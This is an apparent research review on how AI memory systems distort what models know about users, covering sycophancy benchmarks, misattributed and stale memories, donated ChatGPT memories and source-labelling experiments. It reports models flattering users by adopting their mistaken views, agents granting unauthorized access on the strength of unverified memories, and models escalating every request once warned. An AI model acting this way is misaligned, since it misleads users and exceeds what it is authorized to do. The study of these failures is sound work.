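Bensal and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict from the memories whether an answer would flip, hoping that it could filter out harmful ones. It did little better than chance in most versions, probably in part because only a tenth of each small dataset was left for testing. Such a filter might also fail because a memory like "User thinks a short delay is fine" doesn't show that the assistant corrected the user.

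### Three remedies and a recall check

The researchers tried three changes to Mem0, the system with the highest rates on the moral questions, using GPT-5.2 as the answering model. The first adds a warning to the prompt that memories may reflect opinions or misconceptions and are not evidence for any answer. The second changes the role label on the assistant's messages to "user" before Mem0 receives them, so that its extractor will take facts from them too. The third replaces extraction with a summary, 15 to 25% as long as the original, that records what both speakers said.

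A change that made the memory useless would also reduce sycophancy, so recall was tested on LoCoMo-MC10. This multiple-choice version of LoCoMo has 1,986 questions about long conversations, each with ten options.

| | Unchanged Mem0 | Warning in the prompt | Assistant turns relabeled as user turns | Two-sided summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, moral | 41.0% | 26.5% | 20.3% | 12.8% |
| Sycophancy, science | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
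| Accuracy, moral | 56.0% | 69.5% | 76.0% | 83.0% |
| Recall on LoCoMo-MC10 | 73.6% | 72.6% | 75.2% | 75.7% |

The warning reduced sycophancy on the moral questions by about a third without changing the store, but it lowered recall by one point. The two changes that added the assistant's side reduced sycophancy more and slightly improved recall. Even with the summaries, the sycophancy rate was about twice the 6.1% seen with the full chat.

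The relabeling works by making the extractor attribute the assistant's opinions to the user, which produces false memories. In one dialogue, the user recommends breaking up by text message, and the assistant argues for doing it in person. From the original dialogue, Mem0 stored only the preference for texting. After relabeling, it stored that the user prefers a text but "also believes breakups should be in person for respect and empathy". Another memory begins "User holds conflicting views". In both cases, the second opinion was the assistant's.

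So a store full of misattributions led to better answers than one that recorded the user's words correctly but left out the assistant's. Bensal and colleagues conclude that getting the corrective content into memory is what matters for the answer, whether or not it is attributed to the right speaker. The misattributions may also help by making the user appear to hold two opposing opinions, which leaves the model no single opinion to agree with. The researchers treat the method as a probe and warn against deploying it because it corrupts the record of the user. LoCoMo consists of conversations between two people, so the recall check could not reveal this damage.

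The researchers recommend an extractor that keeps the original roles and records both positions, but they did not test one. They also don't propose replacing extraction with their summaries, which cannot reconcile new information with old and would probably get worse as conversations accumulate.

### How much weight the moral results can bear

The dilemmas come from Moral Stories, a crowdsourced dataset that excluded norms its contributors found controversial. Even so, some of the answers are debatable. In one question, a bully demands everyone's lunch money, and Sam wants to keep his. The "correct" answer is to stand up to the bully, and the "sycophantic" one is to leave the room, though many parents would advise leaving.

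The assistant in that dialogue doesn't recommend standing up to the bully either. It suggests telling a trusted adult and concedes that walking away reduces the immediate risk, so even a faithful record of both sides would contain no argument for the answer that MIST scores as correct. In the version where the user gives way, the user says that standing up to bullies can inspire others. This makes a retraction look more powerful than an objection, because in this case only the retraction contained the answer.

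The question also ends with "What should the user do?" A model that has just read about a cautious user might reasonably take this as a request for advice that suits that person. Some of the switches may therefore be personalization rather than error, although the wording is the same in all conditions and so can't by itself explain why Mem0's rate is seven times that of the full chat. The science questions avoid this problem, and on those GPT-5.2's increase was under three percentage points.

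The setup also differs from everyday use in that each store contained a single conversation on exactly the subject of the later question. A real store might hold hundreds of unrelated items and fail to retrieve the relevant one. The researchers used the vendors' hosted services with default settings in March 2026. Mem0 has since started storing the assistant's statements by default, and no published MIST result shows how that changed its rate.

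Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, provide a partial check with real conversations. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Five models then gave personal advice with and without this history. Adding a memory profile of the user made three of them more agreeable, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 mini. For these three, the profile had a larger effect than the conversations. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the conversations but not with the profile, and GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly with either. The study measured how readily models told people they had done nothing wrong, so it supports MIST's finding on moral questions more than its finding on facts.

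### When the full conversation is no safer

Giving a model the full transcript can mislead it about as often as giving it memory, although MIST's results suggest the transcript is a safe alternative. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models with factual questions after dialogues in which the user has mentioned something misleading, such as having learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the misleading view in 18.7% of cases with no memory, 32.7% with the full transcript and 32.5% with Mem0.

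The disagreement most likely arises because the transcript has less of an advantage in these dialogues. Xiang and colleagues wrote the misleading remarks as natural traces of experience or habit and avoided obviously false statements, so an assistant would have little cause to object. If nobody corrected the user, an extractor that ignores the assistant loses no correction. MIST's results support this explanation. When the assistant agreed with the user on its science questions, GPT-5.2's rate was only slightly higher with Mem0 (4.1%) than with the full chat (2.8%).

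Another MemSyco-Bench task comes closer to a claim and its correction. The memory store may contain a user's preference, evidence against acting on it, or both. The small model Qwen3-8B answered 6% of questions correctly when Mem0 retrieved only the preference, and 36% when Mem0 also retrieved the evidence. In the few cases where Mem0 retrieved only the evidence, the model answered 70% correctly. Having the evidence helped a great deal, but the model still often followed the user's preference. In three of the memory systems, 61 to 62% of Qwen3-8B's errors across the benchmark came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

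Warnings also had mixed effects here. Telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate helped when memory and evidence conflicted, but lowered its scores by 13 to 21 points on tasks where it should have used the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" made results worse on average with the full dialogue and with all three memory systems tested.

A transcript can also change a model's position without being summarized. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, had them debate or read at length without any compression, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading texts on political subjects. MIST's dialogues are shorter,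 and its simulated users are less determined than a model instructed to win a debate. But if a user argued skillfully for weeks, the full record could be more persuasive than a one-line memory.

### What happens when the memories are ready-made

Some benchmarks skip extraction and put prewritten memories in the model's input. They measure how readily models follow those memories, but they can't show whether a system dropped the assistant's corrections.

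*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models an average of ten memories about a user, followed by a question that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97.8% of the 200 questions that tested for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best, failing on 59%.

These rates are high partly because the researchers used a search that favored combinations of memories and questions likely to make models fail, and because they counted a failure if any of three answers deferred to the user. If the three answers failed independently, 59% would correspond to about 26% per answer, and 97.8% to about 72%. The benchmark is better for comparing models than for estimating how often ordinary users get a sycophantic answer.

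Pulipaka and colleagues withheld memories below a similarity threshold. Raising the threshold to 60% cut the average sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, but it also raised the failure rate on questions that required memory from 20% to 97%.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared memory systems on 1,700 test items about excessive personalization, which includes sycophancy, irrelevant personal remarks and repetition. Adding memory lowered the models' overall scores by 26.2 to 61.1%. Plain retrieval did less harm than systems that summarize or build a profile of the user, but this advantage comes largely from the tests of irrelevance, so it is weak support for MIST's case against extraction. On resisting false factual claims, where 100 is best, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 without memory, 44.4 with Mem0 and 38.6 with plain retrieval.

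Even accurate memories can mislead a model. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected test items in which every memory was accurate and relevant. The items came from PersistBench, MemSyco-Bench and *MemTrapBench* (2026), which tests how memory can fix a model's reasoning in place or change what it treats as true. Adding the memories lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that had been correct, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these wrong answers followed the memory. For example, a memory may correctly record that the user is a cardiologist who prefers treatment A, while the patient's test results favor treatment B.

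Their remedy changes how the model uses retrieved memories and leaves the stored ones unchanged. The model first considers in what kinds of task each memory could mislead, then decides what the memory may support in the current task, and answers within those limits. With Mem0's memories, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy on MemSyco-Bench from 64.5% to 87.1%. The method can't restore a correction that Mem0 never saved, so the gain must come from better use of the memories it did save. The method also requires several steps for every answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol became 4 to 9 points worse at using valid preferences with three of the five memory systems.

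### Newer models

A benchmark called PASB comes closest to replicating MIST on the models of late 2026. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models in two agent programs that write their own notes. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user pushes a claim, most often a preference or a view about a social situation, over five turns. The program then wipes the conversation, and the agent answers three neutral questions in a new session with only its notes.

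Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it had not. An agent that already accepts a claim is probably more likely to save it, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the saved note. Mao and colleagues have better causal evidence from a test on one model, MiniMax-M3. A strong instruction not to save the claim reduced failures to the level of runs without a note.

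Newer models did much better overall. GPT-5.5 failed in 70.8% of cases in one agent program and 53.5% in the other, while its successor GPT-6 Sol failed in 15.2% and 12.7%. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also had low rates. MIST's exact percentages are therefore probably out of date, but a saved note still more than doubled the failure rate in these newer models.

PASB doesn't compare notes that include the agent's objections with notes that omit them, so it can't show whether the newest models still benefit from a record of both sides. It does show that a correction has to reach the saved notes, since in its tests on MiniMax-M3, editing the saved note reduced later failures more than correcting the agent in conversation did.

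## How selective memory distorts the picture of the user

In the MIST experiments, a memory could report the user's opinion correctly and still do harm when a later model adopted that opinion. A memory store can also be wrong about the user. Suppose a user writes, "I can't face cooking tonight, what's a quick dinner for one?" The assistant suggests an omelette and mentions that a meal-kit subscription would save time, and the user asks how long eggs keep. A poor extractor might save "User wants a meal-kit subscription", which was the assistant's idea, or "User dislikes cooking", which turns a remark about one evening into a trait. It might also save "User lives alone", an inference from "dinner for one" that the user never stated.

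### The assistant's idea becomes the user's view

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to proposals that a user ignores. In each of 160 scenarios, an assistant proposes a lasting arrangement, such as accepting every invitation that fits the user's calendar. In one version the user agrees to make it the default, and in another the user ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. The researchers gave these histories to Hermes and OpenJarvis, two personal agents that write their own memories, and then checked what the agents had saved. In the table below, the last column is the product of the two before it.

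| Agent and model | Accepted proposals kept | Ignored proposals kept | Kept ones recorded as fact | All ignored proposals recorded as fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 89% | 65% | 97% | 63% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 41% | 98% | 40% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 62% | 22% | 86% | 19% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 28% | 29% | 100% | 29% |

OpenJarvis kept proposals the user ignored about as often as ones the user accepted. It very often recorded them as facts, partly because it extracts only facts about the user and has no field for whether the user accepted something. The user's answer had more effect on what Hermes kept, but when Hermes did keep an ignored proposal, it still nearly always recorded it as settled.

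False memories can look convincing, as an example from LangMem shows. The assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors rather than by celebrities, and the user replied by asking when their passport expired. LangMem stored a preference for author-narrated audiobooks and added, as an example, that the user had chosen one. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four models tested followed the supposed preference without checking. One explained its choice as "per your preference for author narration over celebrity reads".

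In MIST, Mem0 produced "conflicting views" memories because the researchers had deliberately relabeled the assistant's turns, but here the labels were correct. The error is avoidable, though. Of the ignored proposals it retained in a smaller test with 40 scenarios, LangMem recorded 77% as general user preferences, compared with 10% for Mem0 and 2% for MemOS. Systems also differed widely in AuthMem-Bench, where an average of 17.8% of claims lost their source.

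Opportunities for this mistake are common. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, Chen and colleagues found 395 proposals about how the assistant would proceed. Users explicitly accepted 7% of them without conditions and ignored 24%. The most common response, at 41%, was to carry on with the proposed activity without saying yes, which may mean they agreed only for that day.

### Can a model tell which words were its own?

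One possible cause is that models lose track of which words they wrote. In psychology, reality monitoring is a person's ability to tell whether a memory came from outside or from their own imagination. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a test of this ability for six models.

Each trial used a pair of words. Sometimes the model received both words and repeated the second, and sometimes it received only the first and supplied the second. It then judged whether it had supplied the second word or been given it. When asked within the same trial, all six models identified their own words every time, since those words had just appeared in the conversation.

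In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they credited 61.5% of their own words to the other party but claimed only 23.7% of the supplied words as theirs. One version of Gemma 3 misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs.

A tendency to answer "supplied" raises one score and lowers the other, so neither shows how well a model can tell the sources apart. Let *H* be the share of its own words that a model correctly claims, and *F* the share of supplied words that it wrongly claims. Signal detection theory combines them as

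*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that guesses scores 0 however strongly it favors one answer, and a model that is right about 84% of both kinds scores 2. Without feedback, most of the models scored close to 0. Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception, with 2.01 on the shorter lists and 1.62 on the longer ones.

Telling the models after each answer whether they were right made their accuracy nearly equal for supplied words (56.5%) and their own (56.7%). But average accuracy over both kinds was 57.4% without feedback and 56.6% with it. On average, feedback removed the tendency to say "supplied" without making the models better at telling the sources apart. Gemma 3 12B began to give the wrong answer systematically.

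The errors in the experiments run in the same direction as the misattributions in memory stores, but they are only indirect evidence of what causes those misattributions. Ranjan and colleagues tested only open Gemma and Llama models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. An isolated word also offers few clues to who wrote it, whereas "I'm vegetarian" in a chat almost certainly came from the user.

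The models in the study answered questions inside the original conversation and did not extract memories. An extractor usually receives a transcript that names the speaker of each turn, which should make its task easier. A model that consolidates old notes without source labels has less information and might do worse.

### A passing remark becomes a trait

After a user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored the memory "User likes Nirvana". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this example from memories that ChatGPT users donated for research. The guess is probably right, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend's party. When another user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, ChatGPT turned that one request into a continuing goal, saving that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet.

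A user's remark can also become outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who enjoys cycling to work and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. The second message never mentions cycling, so a system that looks for contradictions may still treat the first memory as current and recommend a bike ride.

Their benchmark has 400 such conflicts. For each one, the researchers asked directly whether the old fact still held, made a request that wrongly assumed it did, and made an ordinary request that depended on noticing the change. The best model handled 55.2% of these prompts correctly. The plain language models worked from the dialogue history rather than extracted notes, so poor extraction can't explain all the failures.

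Writer models can interpret a remark correctly when the user makes the context plain. In *HabitusMem* (2026), a user who has said they are into jasmine tea later buys some, either for themselves or as a birthday present for their sister. Both writer models tested recorded the purchase as a gift for the sister in all ten gift cases. The Nirvana request had no such explanation, and people rarely tell an assistant why they are asking.

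### An inference becomes a disclosure

A model asked only to help with a sick-leave email can still infer things about the user's job, their health and how they get on with their manager. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) use this example in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* to distinguish memory, which they define as what a system extracts from a user's input, from inference, which goes beyond that input. The distinction is lost if a memory store lists "User asked for a sick-leave email" and "User has a chronic illness" in the same format.

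In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often models make claims about a person that go beyond the facts provided. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set six writing tasks, including a dating profile, a gift recommendation and a description of the person's apartment. A separate model checked every claim about the person. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of these claims were based on a stereotype or had no basis.

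These tasks partly encourage models to invent details. The rate was 58% for the apartment, about which the models knew nothing, and 27% for the gift. When the researchers instead asked the models to list what they could infer and give their evidence, the checking model rejected only 0.7 to 4.6% of the answers. This supports requiring evidence for every memory, as Mozilla's extraction prompt does.

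Sun and colleagues also ran a pilot in which models maintained a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. One profile still included "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The pilot covered two invented people, and its prompt told the models to retain earlier attributes, so the totals are weak evidence about real products. The uncorrected mistake is more informative because the later conversation contained the evidence against it.

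An assistant may invent a detail in a reply, such as a love of hiking in a dating profile. Like the guess about lactose, that detail can reach the store without the writer model inferring anything.

### What 2,050 ChatGPT memories contained

Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT had stored about 80 ordinary users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users exercised their legal right to a copy of their personal data and donated their ChatGPT histories. They had 2,050 memories in total, belonging to 65 of the users. The conversations that produced these memories had 22,971 turns, so even in those conversations ChatGPT saved something after only about 9% of the user's messages.

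The researchers searched the triggering messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and found them in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT saved the other 96% without a detected request. The phrases they list are English, and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. Explicit requests were also rare in larger datasets. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) traced 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates to a direct command, and Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found signs of an explicit request for 0.6% of 12,112 memories.

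When a model saves a memory without being asked, the user usually hasn't chosen the wording and may not know the memory exists. The memory may still be accurate and welcome.

GPT-4o labeled 52% of the 2,050 memories as having psychological content, such as an emotion, belief, intention or desire. One recorded a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions. But 73% of the psychological memories involved desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, while 14% involved emotions, so much of the 52% is less intimate than the word "psychological" suggests. The large share of desires may also reflect how people use a chatbot, since almost any request can be rewritten as something the user wants.

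### Measuring where the memories came from

Dash and colleagues used three measures of how closely the memories followed what users had written. The simplest counts the share of a memory's words that also occur in the user's text. The next uses embeddings to compare meanings. For the last, GPT-4o rated each memory from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated). They repeated each comparison with progressively more text:

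| Text compared with the memory | Average word overlap | GPT-4o's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The message that triggered the memory | 47% | 3.4 |
| That message and the user's earlier ones in the conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| The same, plus earlier memories from the conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| The same, plus memories from past conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

By the study's own definition of its measure, an average of 84% of the words in a memory appear in the comparison text. The study reports this as its headline finding that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what the user wrote, but the figure isn't the share of memories that passed a test.

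Word overlap is also a weak measure of accuracy, because common words match by chance and longer texts contain more of them. The comparison text for the 84% also includes earlier memories, which ChatGPT wrote. If ChatGPT had once saved "User is lactose intolerant" by mistake, a second memory that repeated the claim would count as well grounded.

Average embedding similarity was at least 0.51 for every comparison text, so the memories and messages were about similar subjects. But a memory can be on the right subject and still misstate the user's view.

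GPT-4o's ratings are the closest evidence on this question. When given the fullest comparison text, the model rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The average rating was nearly as high when GPT-4o saw only the user's messages from the same conversation, so earlier memories can't account for most of the apparent support. Two of the researchers checked 50 ratings and agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 93.7% of them.

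Some of the other 16% of words must be ChatGPT's own phrasing, as when it writes "prefers" for "I'd rather have". Others may come from files that users uploaded, which the researchers didn't include in the comparison. The rest could be the writer model's inferences or material from the assistant's replies.

The study can't separate memories based on the user's words from memories that include ChatGPT's additions, because it never compared the memories with ChatGPT's replies. One user asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to "something more interesting", and the resulting memory listed the new job as creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user's message didn't mention that job, so ChatGPT presumably invented it. Given only the user's text, GPT-4o rated the memory weakly supported, the same rating it gave "User likes Nirvana", which needed no contribution from the assistant.

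The assistant may also be the source of a memory that the user's messages support well. Another memory records that a user was unfamiliar with Gantt charts and learned that people use them to manage projects. The user asked the question, but ChatGPT probably gave the explanation. The donated files contain ChatGPT's replies, so researchers could count how many memories are supported only by those replies.

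### What users say about their memories

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example, for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. One user said the model kept changing code to fit a requirement they had given at the start, until they gave up and opened a new session. A combustion student found that their old questions about the subject turned up in unrelated coursework.

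Several interviewees objected to the system inferring things they had never said, and one compared the experience to "running naked". Others wanted to know what it had inferred, with what confidence, and how to delete those inferences. One asked for a warning whenever a new memory would replace an old one, and the option to refuse the change.

These complaints identify problems without showing how common they are. Most participants were students or recent graduates, and several misunderstood the feature. Two thought memory lasted only within a single chat, so some reported errors may have come from ordinary conversation history.

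In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, 18 ChatGPT users judged 215 inferences that the researchers' own software had drawn from their chats. They reacted with more curiosity than distress, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences gave a false or distorted picture of the user, which better accuracy would address, but others were correct and the user didn't want the system to know them.

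### Faithful memories and the chance to correct them

Defenders of current products can reply that most memories are accurate and that users can fix the rest. GPT-4o's ratings support the first claim, and Garimella judged about 65% of memories to be mundane preferences, projects and working habits. Users also have better ways to correct memories than before. ChatGPT now assembles memories through a process OpenAI calls "dreaming" and shows users a summary they can edit. According to The Decoder, they can correct an entry or tell ChatGPT not to mention it again. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that users can also see which information shaped a personalized answer. The donated memories came from the older system, so their error rates may not apply to the new one.

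A low error rate can still affect many people. The 65 users in the donated data had about 32 memories each. If 4% were unsupported, each user had more than one unsupported memory on average, or nearly three counting the weakly supported ones. Some of these were probably true statements from uploaded files, but a false entry about someone's health can matter more than many correct entries about their taste in music.

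Users also have to look at what has been stored to catch mistakes. One of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Those who do look may not see everything; OpenAI warns that the summary "does not necessarily include every detail or source" that ChatGPT can use. Plausible mistakes are also easy to miss. Someone who reads that they prefer author-narrated audiobooks may assume they once said so.

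Checking entries one by one can't reveal what is missing. In the penicillin dialogue, the user would probably accept "User thinks they may be allergic to penicillin" as correct, but the entry wouldn't remind them that they had also heard a reason for doubt and planned to ask about a test. Even if every entry is accurate, together they can make someone seem more certain, or more preoccupied with a subject, than they are.

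Zhang and colleagues propose holding new memories as pending until the user approves, edits or rejects them, and treating significant inferences as hypotheses for the user to confirm. They acknowledge that more control means more effort for the user. In the donated data, asking users to confirm only the memories that GPT-4o rated as inferred or less well supported would have meant about seven questions per user, which seems bearable.

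The harder part is getting a model to identify which memories it should check with the user. In Sun and colleagues' writing tasks, GPT-5.5 flagged 46% of its own claims about people as going beyond the evidence, more than the 39% that the checking model flagged. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its own claims, while the checking model flagged 49% of them, so a memory system built on Qwen3-8B would save many of its guesses without asking the user.

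## Does a later model take account of who said what?

If a memory system saves a guess without asking the user, a source label can still give the reader model a reason for caution. "User has a chronic illness (assistant's inference)" might prompt a question that "User has a chronic illness" would not. This works only if the reader model acts on the label, and two sets of experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether models do. In Kwon's tests, most models relied on a claim just as much when the memory attributed it to a user. Zhan and colleagues found that labels prevented most of the misuse they measured.

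### One claim in seven wordings

Kwon built a task in which a model controls access to a company's resources. The four levels of clearance are viewer, editor, admin and owner. For each request, the model grants access, denies it, or escalates because it can't reliably determine the person's clearance. A fictional employee, Alice, is really a viewer, but the model's only information about her is a memory describing her as an admin.

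Kwon worded this memory in seven ways and gave each version to five models. The table shows how often the models gave Alice access she should not have had.

| Wording of the memory | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, with "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, credited to official records | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
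| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Hedged, with "a user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding "a user states" clearly changed the behavior of only one model, Haiku 4.5, which still granted access in 47% of cases. The 81% figure recurs because of the mix of requests. In a follow-up, all three models tested granted everything an admin may do and refused only what requires an owner. The models were therefore already relying completely on the unattributed claim, so the test can't show whether official records are more persuasive.

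Hedges had a much larger effect. "Probably" stopped the two Claude models from granting access and made the other three grant it less often. "A user thinks" stopped all five. Naming the speaker may therefore help when the phrase also expresses doubt, which "a user states" does not.

When Kwon made Alice an admin but the memory described her as a viewer, all three models tested denied her legitimate requests, so the models weren't simply inclined to say yes. In a second task, models approved expenses based on an inflated budget figure, and attribution again made no difference. Adding "probably" had much less effect than in the first task, and only Haiku 4.5 responded strongly to it. A note that nobody had reconciled the figure worked on all five models.

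Some hedges had almost no effect. Four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like "Alice is an admin". In explaining their decisions, GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the uncertainty in "reportedly". Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases and granted access anyway. A memory such as "User reportedly has a penicillin allergy" may therefore be little better than "User has a penicillin allergy".

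These are small, constructed tests by one independent researcher. Each rate in the table comes from 12 scenarios with six requests each, and some of the other tests are smaller. Kwon presents the rates as descriptions of those scenarios, not as estimates of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

Jhang (2026) tested a similar difference in wording in *Hearsay or Fact?*, using fifteen model setups, some with models from late 2026. The models estimated how likely a statement about an everyday scene was, before and after receiving one more piece of information, which was introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The first wording moved the estimates by an average of 16 to 29 points in the expected direction. With "Someone said that", the estimates moved 2 to 9 points less in 13 of the 15 setups. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the reduction was 5.4 points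 out of 25.3, so hearsay had about four fifths of the effect of a plain statement.

Jhang doesn't claim that this discount is too small, since nobody knows how much to trust an unnamed speaker. The result suggests that Kwon's finding isn't limited to older models. Attribution by itself usually makes only a small difference.

### Tags, warnings and a second source

Kwon also tried leaving the claim unchanged and adding a passive tag marking it as unverified. In the access task, the tag cut wrong grants from 77% to 18% for Sonnet 4.6 and to 33% for Haiku 4.5. Llama's rate fell only to 71%, and the tag had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen.

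In a stronger version, Kwon told the models that the memory was unreliable and that they must escalate any decision depending on it. Wrong grants fell to zero for every model. When Kwon repeated the test with a correct memory, the models decided every request correctly without the instruction but escalated every one with it. The instruction had made them refuse to decide, without making them any better at telling a good memory from a bad one. The passive tag also caused unnecessary escalations, with Haiku 4.5 escalating 74% of requests when the tagged memory was correct.

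The results only partly support Kwon's argument that models ignore the tag because it sits beside a confident sentence, while "probably" changes the claim itself. "Alice is an admin, though this is unverified" also puts a tag after a confident claim, and phrases of that kind reduced wrong grants to between 0% and 27%. Small differences in wording evidently matter, but the tests are too small to show which ones.

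The models could do little but escalate, because they had only the memory to go on. Kwon therefore gave three of them a company directory with Alice's true clearance and told them to check the memory against it. They decided every request correctly and escalated none. Kwon credits the directory more than the instruction, reporting that models with the directory also corrected a flatly worded memory. But the directory was always right, so the test doesn't show what happens when the second source is also out of date.

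A warning did less damage in MIST, perhaps because models can answer many of its questions from their own knowledge and so have something to check against. But a model can't know Alice's clearance, or whether a particular user had a rash as a child, without being told.

### Statements that were once true

A memory can mislead even when everyone was honest and certain. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice really had become an admin but later lost that clearance. When the conversation mentioned the loss, both Mem0 and LangMem recorded it, and Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the loss happened outside the conversation, both products kept the promotion as a current fact, and Sonnet wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0's memory and 75% with LangMem's.

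A hedge would not have helped, because nobody doubted the promotion when they mentioned it. Mem0's record included an approximate date, but the date was recent, so the model had little reason to check. The same could happen with a user's medicines or address. A correctly attributed and confidently worded memory can still need a second source if the fact is likely to change.

To test whether rewriting causes some of the harm, Kwon compared the two products with a store that keeps each message verbatim, preceded by "user:". On the main measure, which counts missing attributions, both products failed every time and the verbatim store never did. Kwon describes the original remarks as hedged, but the published examples are only informal and contain no "probably" or "I think". The result is therefore better evidence that these products omit who said something than that they omit expressions of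 doubt.

In a smaller test that used real hedges, Zep never turned "probably an admin" into an unqualified fact for any of twelve people, but it did so with "rumor has it" for eleven of them.

Keeping the original message helped only Sonnet 4.6, which stopped granting access when it could read the user's actual remark, though it had relied completely on "a user states". The informal wording may have made it clear that the remark was not an official record. The other four models granted access as often as before. Adding the "unverified" tag reduced wrong grants to an average of 17% with the verbatim store, compared with 38% for Mem0 and 37% for LangMem, but Qwen still granted 72%.

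Kwon also changed the extraction prompt so that the writer model kept any hedge, attribution or sign that a claim was unverified. Wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and models could still act on statements people had made confidently. This is more selective than attaching a warning to every memory, because doubt appears only where someone expressed it. Preserving hedges does not protect a store against someone who plants a confident falsehood; that requires separate security measures.

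### Labels with rules attached

After finding that writer models often drop the source of a claim, Zhan and colleagues tested whether this affects what an agent does. They gave seven models a customer-service request that left out a necessary detail, such as the user's home city, along with one memory containing it. The agent was supposed to use the detail if the user had stated it, and to ask or refuse if it came from another source and the user had never confirmed it.

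The models faced 350 cases of each kind under several conditions. These are the averages:

| What the model received | Unauthorized actions | Authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim without its source, plus a general warning | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim without its source, plus a label and rule | 5.8% | 53.9% |
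| Claim with its source, plus a label and rule | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without a source, the models received the same text in both kinds of case, so the two rates in the first row had to be close. Plain attribution, such as "A third-party report says that the user's home city is Asterhaven", lowered unauthorized actions by about ten points, but the models still acted without authorization in four cases out of ten. The general warning reduced authorized and unauthorized actions about equally, much as Kwon's instruction to distrust memory did.

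Zhan and colleagues used the label "Authorized" for claims that the user had stated or endorsed, "Attested" for the assistant's assertions and "Unendorsed" for material from tools. These labels gave the model more than the names of speakers, because the prompt explained what each one permits. An assistant's assertion can't establish what the user intends, and unendorsed evidence can't supply a detail for a protected action until the user confirms it.

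The experiment had no condition that used the labels without explaining them, or that gave the rules with only ordinary attribution in the sentence. So it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels and how much from the rules.

Plain attribution did especially little to stop models from acting on lasting settings that the assistant had proposed and the user had never accepted. Models acted on these settings 68.0% of the time when no source was given and 62.6% of the time when the sentence attributed them to the assistant. The label and rule reduced the rate to 17.7%, and combining them with attribution reduced it to 11.7%. In each of the four conditions, this rate was the highest among the seven kinds of claim tested. The settings were low-risk, which may have made the models less careful.

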